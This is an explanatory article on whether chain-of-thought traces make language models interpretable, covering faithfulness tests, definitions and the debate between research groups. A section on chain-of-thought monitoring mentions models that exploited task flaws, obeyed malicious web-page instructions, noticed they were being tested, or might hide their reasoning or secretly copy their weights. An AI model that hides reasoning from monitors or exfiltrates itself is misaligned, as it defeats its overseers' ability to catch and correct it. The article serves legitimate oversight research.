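# Whether step-by-step reasoning makes language models more interpretable

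## How step-by-step reasoning came to be called interpretable

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. Since about 2022, users and developers have often had these models write out intermediate steps before answering, by asking for them in the prompt or by training the model to produce them without being asked. The text between the question and the final answer is called a chain of thought, or reasoning trace. Models that write traces answer more hard questions correctly. Many papers also call these models interpretable, explainable or transparent, because a person can read the steps.

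Better answers alone don't justify calling step-by-step reasoning interpretable. A reader sees the written steps, but the model produces its answer through arithmetic on large arrays of numbers, and it takes experiments to find out how well the text describes that arithmetic. The two are connected at one point, because the network uses the arithmetic to turn text into more text.

### How a network produces a trace

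Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, the network computes a probability for each token in its vocabulary as the next one. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write the probability of a whole text as a product of these predictions, one for each token given all the tokens before it. For a text of three tokens, $a$, $b$ and $c$, that gives:

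$$P(a, b, c) = P(a) \cdot P(b \mid a) \cdot P(c \mid a, b)$$

The network produces one token per forward pass, which is a single run through all its layers. The pass begins by replacing each input token with a vector, a long list of numbers, and each layer then adds something to these vectors. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) studies Gaperon, a model with 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers.

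Each layer has two parts. The first consists of attention heads. For a given position in the text, a head computes a weight for that position and every earlier one, forms a weighted sum of information from their vectors, and adds the result to the vector at the given position. Attention therefore carries information only from earlier tokens to later ones. The second part is the MLP (multilayer perceptron), which Ferrando and colleagues call the feedforward network. For each position separately, it multiplies the vector by one matrix, applies a simple non-linear function to each resulting number, multiplies by a second matrix, and adds the result to the original vector. In one common interpretation, the first matrix holds pattern detectors, and the second holds what the layer adds when a pattern is present.

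After the last layer, the network converts the vector at the final position into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and then converts the scores into probabilities. The software samples one token from these probabilities, appends it to the input and runs the network again.

This loop gives the trace a possible role in the computation. Inside the network, information travels only upwards. A head in layer 20 can draw on the output of layer 19 at earlier positions, but nothing layer 20 computes can get back down to layer 5. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) points out that the only way back is through the written token, which enters again at the bottom. A computation with more consecutive steps than the layers can perform therefore has to pass through the text at some point. Korbak and colleagues add that this guarantees only that useful information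 is somewhere in the trace, not that a person can decode it.

A school problem makes the loop concrete. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, take the question of the perimeter of a right triangle with legs of 5 cm and 12 cm. A typical trace has six steps:

1. The perimeter is the sum of all sides.
2. Two sides are known, and the third, the hypotenuse, is missing.
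3. By the Pythagorean theorem, $a^2 + b^2 = c^2$.
4. $c^2 = 5^2 + 12^2 = 25 + 144 = 169$.
5. $c = \sqrt{169} = 13$ cm.
6. The perimeter is $5 + 12 + 13 = 30$ cm.

To answer at once, a model would need to do the squaring, the adding, the root and the final sum in a single pass through the layers, or else have memorised the answer. With the trace, it can spread this work over many passes. By the time the model reaches step 6, the 13 from step 5 is part of the input, and attention heads can use it just as they can use the 5 and the 12 in the question. But they may not, because the 5-12-13 triangle is a stock textbook example. The model may well produce 30 from memory whatever step 5 contains, and the trace would look the same.

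### Getting the steps by prompting

Before 2022, most models that wrote intermediate steps had been trained on examples of them. *Towards Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022), a survey, lists the "scratchpads" of Nye and colleagues as one forerunner. This training needs many written solutions, which are expensive to produce. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) got models to write the steps without extra training by putting a few worked examples, usually eight, before each new question.

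In one example, Roger has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans of 3. An ordinary prompt gives this question and only the answer, 11. The chain-of-thought prompt includes the working: 2 cans of 3 make 6, and 5 + 6 = 11. Both prompts then ask about a cafeteria that has 23 apples, uses 20 and buys 6 more. After the ordinary prompt, the model answered 27. After the chain-of-thought prompt, the same model, with unchanged weights, wrote out 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and answered 9.

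On GSM8K, a benchmark of mathematical word problems, the method more than doubled the accuracy of the largest GPT and PaLM models (from OpenAI and Google). It did not help models with fewer than roughly 100 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). These smaller models wrote fluent but illogical steps and did worse than without them. When the worked examples put the reasoning after the answer, accuracy fell to about the level of ordinary prompting. Kojima and colleagues showed in the same year that the instruction "Let's think step by step" alone could also produce a trace.

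Wei and colleagues wrote that one advantage of chain-of-thought prompting is that the trace provides "an interpretable window into the behavior of the model", suggesting how the model might have reached an answer and where it went wrong. They cautioned that "fully characterizing a model's computations that support an answer remains an open question". They read 50 traces from one model, LaMDA 137B, that led to correct answers, and found all but two logically and mathematically sound. Of 50 traces that led to wrong answers, 46% were almost right apart from a slip such as a calculator error or a missing step, and the other 54% had major errors of understanding or coherence. Reading traces this way can show where the written argument goes wrong, but it doesn't establish whether the model's computation went wrong at the same place.

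### Getting the steps by training

In September 2024, OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* introduced o1, a model that writes a long reasoning trace before every answer without being prompted to. OpenAI had trained it by reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts at a task and training makes the higher-scoring attempts more likely. The announcement does not specify exactly what earned a reward. On the 2024 AIME, a math competition for strong American high-school students, o1 solved an average of 74% of the problems with one attempt each, compared with 12% for OpenAI's earlier GPT-4o.

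The Chinese company DeepSeek-AI was more forthcoming. DeepSeek-AI, in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), set out the training of a model named DeepSeek-R1-Zero in enough detail to follow. For each question the model writes 16 attempts, each with a trace and an answer, and every attempt receives the sum of two rewards with equal weight. The accuracy reward depends on the final answer alone: a program compares a mathematical result with the known solution, or runs submitted code against test cases. The format reward depends on whether the trace stands between the prescribed opening and closing tags. The procedure then compares each attempt's reward $r_i$ with the rest of its group:

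$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Suppose that 4 of the 16 attempts are correct and that all 16 use the tags. The correct ones then get an advantage $A_i$ of about +1.7 and the wrong ones about −0.6, and the update makes the whole text of a correct attempt more likely, including its steps. In the triangle example, a clear derivation and a muddled one get the same reward if both end in 30, while a clear derivation with a slip in the last line gets no accuracy reward. During training, the model's AIME accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9% and its traces grew much longer.

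This scheme does not reward a trace for explaining the answer. Korbak and colleagues compare traces under such training to the network's internal activations, because the procedure shapes both only through their contribution to a highly rewarded answer. *DeepSeek-R1* nevertheless describes the tags as marking off the model's thought process, "enhancing interpretability", although they establish only which part of the output is the trace.

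The later model, DeepSeek-R1, is a partial exception. R1-Zero's traces were hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese, so DeepSeek-AI added a reward equal to the proportion of words in the target language, which slightly reduced performance. For general queries, it also used a reward model, a second network that scored the trace and final response together for harmlessness. These rewards favour readable, harmless text, but neither compares the trace with the computation that produced the answer.

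OpenAI said that o1's reasoning trace lets the company "read the mind" of the model, for instance to look for signs that it is manipulating a user, provided the trace is "faithful and legible". This means roughly that the trace describes what really produced the answer and that a person can follow it. OpenAI added that this requires not training the trace for policy compliance or user preferences, a stricter rule than DeepSeek-AI followed with R1. OpenAI also withheld the raw traces from users and showed them a model-written summary instead.

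Researchers have tried other ways of seeing how a system reached its answer. One is to use an external aid, which is a program, solver, tool or separate model call that does part of the reasoning outside the passes that write the answer. For example, a model writes `sqrt(5**2 + 12**2)` and a Python interpreter returns 13. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability study the network itself and try to locate the vectors, attention heads and MLPs responsible for a given output.

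### How common the claim is

Barez and colleagues argue that a trace alone is not enough to explain a model, and they tried to count how many papers rely on one. They collected the 1,000 most recent papers that were at least eight pages long and had "CoT", "chain-of-thought" or "chain-based reasoning" in the abstract. The papers dated from 30 April 2024 to 5 June 2025. They then used GPT-4o to sort the papers into five levels.

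| Level | What places a paper there | Share |
|---|---|---|
| L0, no claim | No talk of interpretability, explainability or transparency in connection with the trace | 63.1% together with L1 |
| L1, rhetorical | Such talk serves only as framing; without it, no method or conclusion would change | (see L0) |
| L2, presentational | People see the trace as an explanation, but no method or central claim rests on it | 15.2% |
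| L3, methodological | A component of the method treats the trace as a valid account of the model's process, for example by diagnosing errors from it | 18.6% |
| L4, safety or deployment | Oversight, detection of deception or a case for deployment relies on the trace | 3.1% |

GPT-4o was instructed to consider which of a paper's claims would become false if someone proved that traces do not reflect the model's computation. If a method, metric or safety argument would fail, the paper belonged in L3 or L4. Those two levels add up to 21.7%, and the monthly share did not decline over the period.

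The figure is probably too high. One human annotator classified 100 of the papers, chosen at random, without seeing GPT-4o's labels. The two agreed "within one level" on 80% of them. That standard is lenient, because it counts a paper rated L2 by the human and L3 by GPT-4o as agreement, and the headline figure depends on the boundary between those levels. GPT-4o put ten papers in L3 or L4 that the annotator placed lower, nine of them at L0. Most of the disagreements concerned papers that use traces inside a method, such as for a reward signal, without claiming that the traces explain anything. The rubric makes this confusion likely, because its examples of L3 include rewarding individual steps and filtering training data by reasoning quality, which can both raise accuracy whether or not the steps describe the computation. If the sample is typical and the annotator is right, the share falls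 to around 12%, plus any papers GPT-4o wrongly placed below L3, a number Barez and colleagues do not report.

GPT-4o also judged each paper from excerpts totaling at most 12,000 characters. These included the abstract, parts of the introduction and the closing sections, and the sentences around certain keywords. Papers with none of the keywords were classed as L0 without being read. Changing the method can change the results considerably. In a July 2025 version, Barez and colleagues used three looser classes and a prompt that began by asserting that chain of thought is not interpretable, and 17 of 27 papers on autonomous vehicles counted as making the claim. In the revision, 14 of 37 papers did in the nearest category, autonomous robots.

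The other high-stakes fields in the revision are medicine, where 14 of 35 papers are in L3 or L4, and law and finance, where 3 of 13 are. These groups are small, and a rough 95% interval for the medical share runs from about a quarter to somewhat over half. The rubric may also widen the gap between these fields and the rest, because its definition of L4 mentions medical, legal, financial and autonomous systems.

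Medicine shows why the difference between the levels matters. Some of the systems in these papers take a patient's data, such as a slice of a chest scan, and return a diagnosis with written steps. A doctor can check those steps against medical knowledge, and the check is useful even if the model reached the diagnosis by matching the scan to similar ones in its training data. But a doctor who reads the steps to learn what the model relied on, and so when it is likely to fail, needs them to describe how the model actually reached the diagnosis.

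Researchers who focus on interpretability use chain of thought less than the headline figure might suggest. In a second count, Barez and colleagues examined 276 recent papers with interpretability as a central goal. Chain of thought was absent from 165 of them, part of the proposed method in 81, and itself the means of interpretation in 20 (7.2%).

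## What "interpretable" can mean for a reasoning trace

Calling a model with a readable trace "interpretable" can mean different things. A doctor might mean that she can check the model's written diagnosis, or that she can tell what the model relied on to reach it.

The ambiguity is older than chain-of-thought prompting. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, found that machine learning papers used "interpretability" for several distinct ideas, often without defining it. He grouped these ideas into transparency and post-hoc interpretability. A model is transparent to the extent that a person understands how it works. The strictest form, simulatability, requires that a person could work through every calculation from the input and parameters in a reasonable time. A looser form, decomposability, requires each input, parameter and calculation to have an intuitive meaning.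 Post-hoc interpretations give useful information about a model's predictions but often leave its mechanism unexplained. They include pictures of what a network has learned, lists of similar past cases, and justifications in words. Lipton described a system in which one model learned to choose actions and a second, trained on human players' explanations, put those choices into words. He warned that the second model's explanations might look plausible without describing the decisions faithfully.

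Nobody can simulate a language model with billions of parameters by hand. A reader can work through the six steps of the triangle solution in a minute, but that simulates only the text. The trace also doesn't fit neatly into Lipton's scheme, because it is a verbal justification, like many post-hoc explanations, but the model writes it before the answer and then uses it as input. If the passes that write step 6 use the 13 from step 5, the trace is a visible part of the mechanism. If the network had already computed 30 before it wrote anything, the trace is a post-hoc explanation even though it appears before the answer.

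Lipton concluded that anyone making a claim about interpretability should define the term. For reasoning traces, researchers mostly mean one of four properties: legibility, plausibility, faithfulness or monitorability.

### Legibility and plausibility

A trace is legible if a reader can follow it. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to grade legibility from 0 to 4. A 0 means the text is gibberish or in a different language from the prompt, and a 4 means it is easy to follow throughout. A trace can score a 4 even if its reasoning is confused or contains no information about the answer.

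They also grade coverage, which is whether the trace contains all the reasoning the user would need to reach the model's output. The triangle solution has full coverage because anyone can get from its steps to 30, and it would still have full coverage if the network had copied the 30 from somewhere. Coverage therefore differs from completeness, which requires the trace to mention every factor that was decisive for the model's own answer.

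A trace is plausible if a reader finds it a convincing reason for the answer. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) argues that human judgement of explanations can measure only plausibility, because people who understood the model well enough to judge whether an explanation described it correctly would not need the explanation. A follow-up paper, *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), adds that an explanation can be convincing whether or not the model's prediction was right. When Wei and colleagues judged traces to be sound, they checked the text against logic and mathematics, and a model that had reached its answers by a different process could have passed the same check.

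Jacovi and Goldberg describe a judge who sees a model's prediction about whether a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes to be the model's reasoning. They suggest that a convincing but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, because an obviously poor one would at least make the judge suspicious.

### Faithfulness

Jacovi and Goldberg call an explanation faithful to the extent that it accurately represents the reasoning process behind the prediction. It isn't obvious how six lines of text could accurately represent billions of multiplications. Barez and colleagues answer with causal abstraction, a simplified account that may leave out most of the detail if it keeps the causes that matter and correctly describes how they affect one another.

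According to the triangle trace, the model found that $c^2 = 169$, took the square root to get 13, and added 5 and 12 to get a perimeter of 30. For this to be a correct abstraction, something in the model's computation has to correspond to $c^2$. If an experimenter changed its value to 196, the model should then get $c = 14$ and a perimeter of 31. The trace need not describe how the network stores the number, which may be spread over thousands of vector entries. But if the model still answers 30 after the change, the trace is at best a partial account of what produced the answer. Researchers who replace parts of a network with readable substitutes hold the substitutes to a similar standard.

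Barez and colleagues break faithfulness down into four conditions:

- Causal relevance: the individual steps matter to the answer. If someone can replace a step with its negation and the model still gives the same answer, the step is irrelevant.
- Causal dependence: the conclusion rests on the written reasoning. This fails when the reasoning is a rationalisation and other factors led to the conclusion.
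- Completeness: the trace discloses all the critical causes.
- Soundness: the reasoning meets the relevant standards of correctness, such as those of logic or law.

Of the four conditions, soundness fits least well. Barez and colleagues call it "not a strict requirement", because a model can itself reason badly, but then describe all four conditions as jointly necessary. Their definition supports the first statement. Suppose a model miscalculates $5^2 + 12^2$ as 159, writes 159 in the trace and continues from there. The trace is unsound, but it correctly describes the cause of the wrong answer, which is what anyone debugging the model would want. Jacovi and Goldberg likewise insist that researchers should be able to interpret wrong predictions as well as right ones, and advise against using correct answers to evaluate faithfulness.

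Causal dependence and completeness also overlap in the paper. To illustrate a failure of dependence, Barez and colleagues add the false line "5 cm + 12 cm + 13 cm = 32 cm" to the triangle prompt. A model may then copy 32 into step 6 and give it as the answer without mentioning where it came from. But the answer could still depend on step 6, because the model might answer 30 if someone corrected the 32 to 30 there. The trace is incomplete because it omits the source of the number. The term "causal dependence" is clearer if it covers only whether changing the written steps would change the answer or make it less likely.

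No test measures faithfulness directly. Emmons and colleagues point out that a direct measurement would require a full interpretation of the model's internal computation as a reasoning process, which nobody has. Researchers instead test for consequences they would expect of faithful reasoning. For instance, they edit a step and see whether the answer changes, or add a hint to the prompt and check whether a model swayed by the hint mentions it. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that these proxies rest on different assumptions and may capture different aspects of faithfulness, so their results can vary across tasks and models.

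Jacovi and Goldberg also propose asking how faithful an explanation is for a particular model and task, or for a particular kind of input, rather than whether it is faithful at all. An explanation simplifies, so on some inputs it will differ from what the model did, and a counterexample is easy to find for any method. Under their proposal, an explanation could be faithful enough to use on one task but not on another.

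### Monitorability

One definition of monitorability, quoted in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026), is "a monitor's ability to accurately predict a specified property of an agent's actions". The monitor may be a person or, more often, another language model, and the experimenter chooses the property. In *Monitoring Monitorability*, Guan, Wang and colleagues propose three kinds of test, covering the effect of a change to the prompt, the process the model followed, and properties of the outcome. For example, a monitor might be asked whether the model used a certain theorem or cheated on a task.

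Explanations can make a model's errors fully monitorable, in current terms, without being faithful to how the model decides. In an older paper, Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a model whose explanations highlight the input words that supposedly mattered most. When the model is right, random content words are highlighted, and when it is wrong, random punctuation marks are. Users trust the better-looking explanations and so make better decisions, although the highlights have nothing to do with how the model decides.

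Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, looked for the same separation in real models. In one of their two studies, an open-weight reasoning model, DeepSeek-14B, analysed code for security vulnerabilities. The researchers found a direction in the model's activations that was associated with the step of identifying a vulnerability. When they fixed the activations at their average value along that direction, the model changed its verdict in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 for each of five random directions. This is modest evidence that activity related to the written step helped produce the verdict.

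A jury of three OpenAI models then read the code, the trace, the model's answer and a reference answer, and graded each analysis as correct, partially correct or incorrect. The jury matched the human label in 42% of cases, while always choosing "correct" would have matched it in 53%. In one case, all three accepted a claim that null characters inside a string would cause a buffer overflow, although the functions involved all stop at the same null character. So a monitor can fail even when it has all the relevant text. But judging a security analysis may be harder than noticing a stated plan to cheat, so the result may not apply to monitors that only look for such plans.

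The other study added a hint from a supposed authority to factual questions. On a small set of cases, a monitor correctly identified whether the hint had changed the answer, while seven analyses of the network's internals failed to isolate a compact mechanism behind the change. The monitor succeeded even though no one had verified that the traces were faithful. However, a rule based only on the final answer did equally well, so the trace may have added nothing. Li and colleagues therefore count a behaviour as monitorable only if the monitor beats a baseline on cases held back for testing.

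### Four models with the same trace

The triangle problem illustrates these differences. Suppose the prompt also contains the line "Answer key: 30 cm", and four models all print the same six correct steps and the answer 30.

- The computing model ignores the key. It works out 13 and writes it in step 5, and later passes read it there and add it to 5 and 12.
- The recalling model met this triangle many times in training. It settles on 30 as soon as it has processed the question, and writes the steps because worked solutions in its training data usually have them.
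- The private-code model uses its wording as storage. In training, some phrases acquired a role that no reader would guess. The words "is missing" in step 2, for example, carry a partial result that later passes decode, while the numbers in the trace play no part.
- The copying model takes the 30 in step 6 from the key, and takes its final answer from step 6.

One could tell the models apart by editing the text and letting each model continue from there. Changing the 13 in step 5 to 14 would change the computing model's answer to 31 and leave the others at 30. Rewording "is missing" as "is unknown" would affect only the private-code model, and changing the key to 32 cm would affect only the copying model. The recalling model would still answer 30 after any of these edits.

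| Imagined model | Legible and plausible | Answer depends on the steps | Steps work through their ordinary meaning | Complete | Faithful | A monitor's guess that the model ignored the key |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Right |
| Recalling | Yes | No | They do no work | No | No | Right |
| Private-code | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | Right |
| Copying | Yes | Only on step 6 | Yes, in step 6 | No | No | Wrong |

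Monitorability depends on a monitor's record over many cases, so the last column does not measure it. The four texts are identical, so a monitor that is given only the prompt and the output must classify all four models the same way, and it will be wrong about the copying model. If copying models usually wrote "the key gives 30", the monitor would do well, even if the rest of their traces played no part in producing the answer. If the monitor only had to detect whether the answer is 30, it would be right every time.

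A real model may not fit into just one row. For this triangle, it might compute the hypotenuse from its steps but recall the final sum, and it might not do the same for a triangle with legs of 37 and 58.

### The argument for reading a trace as an explanation

The claim that a trace explains the answer needs more than a readable text. Spelled out, the argument has four premises:

1. The text of the trace is readable.
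2. The answer depends on the text.
3. The steps do their work through their ordinary meaning.
4. The trace omits nothing decisive.

If all four premises hold, we can learn why the model answered as it did by reading the trace. The recalling model is a counterexample to premise 2, the private-code model to premise 3, and the copying model to premise 4.

Even then, the trace explains only how the model got from the question to the answer. Barez and colleagues observe that a trace does not explain why a model chose one line of reasoning over another. The computing model's trace, for example, contains the Pythagorean theorem but not the reason the model used it.

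Few dispute premise 1 for current models. Emmons and colleagues found that five reasoning models had average legibility scores above 97% of the maximum, counting only correct answers to hard questions. It is less certain that models will stay this legible.

The two sides differ on Premise 2 mainly because they consider different types of task. Barez and colleagues cite experiments in which models kept their answers after someone had removed or altered steps. In the talk *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, Korbak replies that researchers have overstated the problem by concentrating on tasks that models can do without a trace. On such tasks, the written reasoning can be mere performance. Li and colleagues credit an earlier paper by Emmons and co-authors with distinguishing chain of thought as rationalisation from chain of thought as computation. Barez and colleagues accept that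 the trace may be part of the computation on hard tasks, and discuss judging faithfulness task by task.

On premise 3, Korbak and colleagues rely on pretraining, in which a model learns to continue human text. They expect this to make the model strongly inclined, though not guaranteed, to use words much as people do. Barez and colleagues cite models that improved when they could write meaningless filler, and models that learned about as well from corrupted traces as from correct ones. Given such results, a gain in accuracy doesn't reliably show that the model is using what the steps mean.

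The sharpest disagreement is over premise 4. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) object to experiments that call a trace unfaithful because it doesn't mention a hint that changed the answer. They argue that a network's computation is spread over many components at once, and that nobody can turn it into a linear narrative without losing something. A missing hint may therefore mean only that the trace is incomplete. For example, a model might carry out the six steps, be unsure of the result, and settle on 30 because the answer key agrees. If its trace gives only the steps, it correctly describes one cause of the answer and omits another. Zaman and Srivastava would not call the trace unfaithful for that omission alone. Barez and colleagues would if the key was critical, because they make completeness a condition of faithfulness.

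Much of this dispute is about the word "faithful". Both sides allow a trace to leave things out, and Barez and colleagues say explicitly that it need not put every internal computation into words. The argument above, however, requires that the trace omit nothing decisive. In the experiments at issue, researchers count only the cases in which the model switched to the hinted answer. If the hint caused the switch, it was decisive, so premise 4 fails for any trace that leaves it out, even if Zaman and Srivastava are right that the written steps also contributed to the answer.

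### The case for monitoring without a complete explanation

Korbak and colleagues argue that traces are useful for oversight even though they are incomplete. They describe an automated monitor that reads a model's trace, along with other relevant information, and flags signs of harmful behaviour. The developer can then block the response, replace it with a safer action or examine it more closely. The trace only has to contain enough for the monitor to detect that something is wrong, even if it leaves out some of what led to the action.

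They give two reasons to expect this. One is that a long enough computation has to pass through the written text. The most serious harms, such as a sophisticated cyberattack or a model secretly copying its own weights to another computer, would probably take a lot of planning. If the model needs the trace as working memory for the plan and uses words in their normal senses, the monitor should be able to read part of the plan.

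The other reason is propensity, meaning that models often write down reasoning even when they don't need to. Korbak and colleagues cite cases in which models exploited flaws in a task or obeyed malicious instructions on a web page, and wrote phrases such as "Let's hack" in their traces. They also mention that traces have helped researchers spot faulty evaluations, including ones in which the model detected that it was being tested. They acknowledge that it is unclear how much of this success is due to necessity and how much to propensity. The difference matters because a model that writes down its reasoning only out of habit might stop if it had a reason to hide it.

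Korbak and colleagues call monitorability fragile because ordinary development choices could destroy it. Reinforcement learning on final answers doesn't reward a model for keeping its trace in clear English, so more of this training might let the trace drift away from it. Directly rewarding short, correct or inoffensive traces might make them describe the model's decisions less well. Rewarding answers that look good may also change the traces indirectly, because the same weights produce both. Developers could also move to architectures that do long reasoning in vectors without writing it down. Korbak and colleagues recommend that developers measure monitorability, publish the results, and take them into account when training and releasing models, for instance by going back to an earlier version if the measure drops.

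Barez and colleagues also recommend continuing to use traces for monitoring, and Yoshua Bengio is an author of both papers. The positions are compatible because the case for monitoring uses weaker versions of the premises. It requires that the answer or action depend on the text when the task is hard, and that the monitor understand the text. It doesn't need premise 4. It may not need a text that people can read, since Emmons and colleagues suggest that an AI monitor might understand traces that a person can't.

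Signs of misbehaviour in a trace are also much more informative than their absence. A written plan to cheat is a good reason to investigate, even if the trace is wrong about other things. A harmless-looking trace is weaker evidence of safety, because some dangerous actions take little reasoning, and on hard tasks the incriminating part may stay in the activations while the rest is written out. Korbak and colleagues warn that monitoring could therefore create a false sense of safety, and want it used alongside other safety research, including research on the network's internals.

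A good monitor for one property is not a general explanation of the model. A monitor that reliably catches cheating on programming tasks would not help a doctor tell whether a diagnosis came from the scan or from a note in the patient's file. The doctor would need a monitor for that property, tested on cases where the experimenters knew which of the two the model had used.

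## Whether the answer depends on the written steps

If a model would have given the same answer whatever it had written, a reader can't learn from its steps why it gave that answer. Premise 2 is that the answer depends on the text. There is a theoretical reason to believe this for very long calculations, but most questions require experiments. Since 2023, researchers have run these by cutting traces short, inserting mistakes into them, and having models continue them many times from different points.

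### What the network's fixed depth implies

A forward pass has a fixed number of layers, so a calculation that needs more consecutive steps than those layers can perform has to pass through the written text. *State over Tokens* (2025) describes the written tokens as carrying state from one cycle of computation to the next so that a process can continue, and it separates this role from what the tokens mean when read as English. For premise 2, it is enough that the answer depends on the tokens in some way.

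Although the argument shows that a model of fixed depth can't solve every problem without writing out steps, a particular answer may not have depended on its written trace, because the trace may contain more steps than the calculation requires. For example, adding eight numbers one at a time takes seven sequential additions. Adding them in pairs takes only three rounds, because a network can do the additions within each round in parallel. If the network memorised the sum in training, it doesn't need to add at all.

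### Cutting and editing the trace

The computing and recalling models of the triangle problem correspond to what *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026) calls step-by-step and skip-step reasoning. Editing a written step can show which kind a model is using. For the question $(3 + 4) \times 2$, the written step is $7 \times 2$. If an experimenter changes the step to $8 \times 2$ but not the question, step-by-step reasoning gives 16 and skip-step reasoning gives 14.

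*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports several tests of this kind on a 175-billion-parameter assistant model at the AI company Anthropic. The researchers used eight sets of multiple-choice questions and sampled 100 traces per question. The traces averaged four sentences, which is short by current standards.

In the first test, the researchers cut each trace after every sentence in turn and asked the model to answer immediately. They recorded how often this answer matched the one the model gave after the complete trace. They then plotted the percentage of matches against the fraction of the trace provided and measured the area between the curve and the 100% line, called the area over the curve (AOC). Suppose that, for four-sentence traces, the answers match 40% of the time with no trace, then 50%, 60%, 80% and 100% after one, two,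 three and four sentences. With straight lines between the points, the AOC is 0.35. An AOC of 0 would mean that the model always gave its final answer, even with none of the trace.

In the second test, another model rewrote one sentence to contain a mistake, and the original model continued the trace from there. In one question, 30% of a population owned a television and 24% of those owners had at least four, so the correct answer was 7.2%. After the researchers changed the 24% in the trace to 20%, the original model worked out 6%, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67%. The AOC for this test measures how often a mistake at each point in the trace changed the answer.

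| Questions | AOC, trace cut short | AOC, mistake added | Accuracy without trace | Accuracy with trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra word problems) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28% | 43% |
| LogiQA (logic, from a civil-service exam) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42% | 43% |
| MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 0.12 | 0.21 | 68% | 71% |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a text continues) | 0.12 | 0.23 | 71% | 66% |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96% | 96% |

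The written steps changed the model's final answer more than 60% of the time on AQuA but less than 10% of the time on ARC Easy, so the same model relied heavily on its steps for one kind of question and hardly at all for another. Accuracy gains were a poor guide to this reliance. On LogiQA, the steps often changed the answer but barely improved accuracy, and on HellaSwag they reduced it.

The second test gave higher scores than the first on all eight sets of questions. The two tests measure somewhat different things. Cutting a trace shows whether the model needs the missing sentences, since it can still work out the answer without them. Adding a mistake shows whether the text can influence the model, which it may do even when the model could have answered without it. On ARC Easy, the model almost never needed the trace, but a false step still occasionally misled it.

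Lanham and colleagues also reworded the early part of the traces, which left accuracy about the same. In another test, they replaced the whole trace with rows of dots, and accuracy was no better than with no trace. So in this model, the benefit didn't come from the traces' exact wording or from extra passes through the network alone.

### Larger models and longer traces

Lanham and colleagues measured how often models of different sizes gave the same answer with and without a trace. On seven of the eight sets of questions, the 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer more often than the 175-billion-parameter model. Models with fewer than 13 billion parameters gained little from traces, and on most sets they changed their answers less often. On addition problems with between 2 and 16 numbers, a trace made less difference in larger models and on easier problems.

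The paper concluded that larger models produce less faithful reasoning on most of these tasks. Its measure supports the narrower claim that the largest model needed a trace less often to reach its answer, which would be expected on any fixed set of questions as models improve. A larger model may still rely on its traces for questions that are hard for it. The 13-billion-parameter model depended on its traces more than any other model on every question set except AQuA and LogiQA, the two on which the largest model was least accurate.

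Reasoning training has since produced much longer traces, and the answer may depend on only part of a long trace. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, measured the probability of the final answer at the end of each step in several families of reasoning models. The models typically moved between temporary guesses and then jumped to a stable, high-confidence answer, often in a single step and well before the end of the trace. Later steps left the probability unchanged. The researchers could also locate this jump from the network's activations, and stopping the models there shortened traces by up to 55% with a negligible effect on performance.

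### The last line

A changed answer can also mislead researchers about what the model used. Most traces end by stating the answer, so a model can copy the last line and ignore the derivation above it. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) tests this by taking correct solutions to GSM8K word problems that end with "The answer is" and a number, and replacing only that number with a wrong one. Mistral-7B, an open-weight model, followed the wrong last line in 98% of cases and the correct steps in 2%.

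The model could use the steps, but when it was also given an explicit answer, it gave the answer precedence. In one of the paper's tests, it got 58% of the problems right when given the steps without an answer line, compared with 6% when given only the question.

The results of tests that corrupt a trace can depend on where the answer appears in it. If the experimenter inserts a mistake and the wrong result also appears in the last line, the model may change its answer because of that line alone. If a middle step is corrupted but the right answer remains at the end, the model's answer may stay the same even if the model can use the steps. Lanham and colleagues avoided the second problem by having the model rewrite the rest of the trace after the mistake. They also reworded only the beginnings of traces, because the final sentences nearly always revealed the answer. But their tests can't distinguish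 a model that uses every step from one that takes its answer from the last sentence of the rewritten trace.

### Silent corrections and second routes

Sometimes a reasoning trace contains an error but the final answer is still correct. Barez and colleagues describe a case in which a model first calculates a triangle's hypotenuse as 16, then later writes that it is adding the hypotenuse, 13, to the other two sides, without mentioning the change. They cite similar errors documented by Arcuschin and colleagues, and solutions to university-level competition problems in which the model made a nonsensical leap and still gave the correct answer. In these cases, the model must have reached the right answer in a way the trace doesn't show.

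Such a case is evidence that the answer didn't depend on the number 16, but the answer may still have depended on the step. As Barez and colleagues point out, an erroneous step can help the model reach its conclusion, for instance by getting it to move on to the perimeter once it has a third side. A silent correction in one trace also doesn't mean that the model would have ignored a correct 13.

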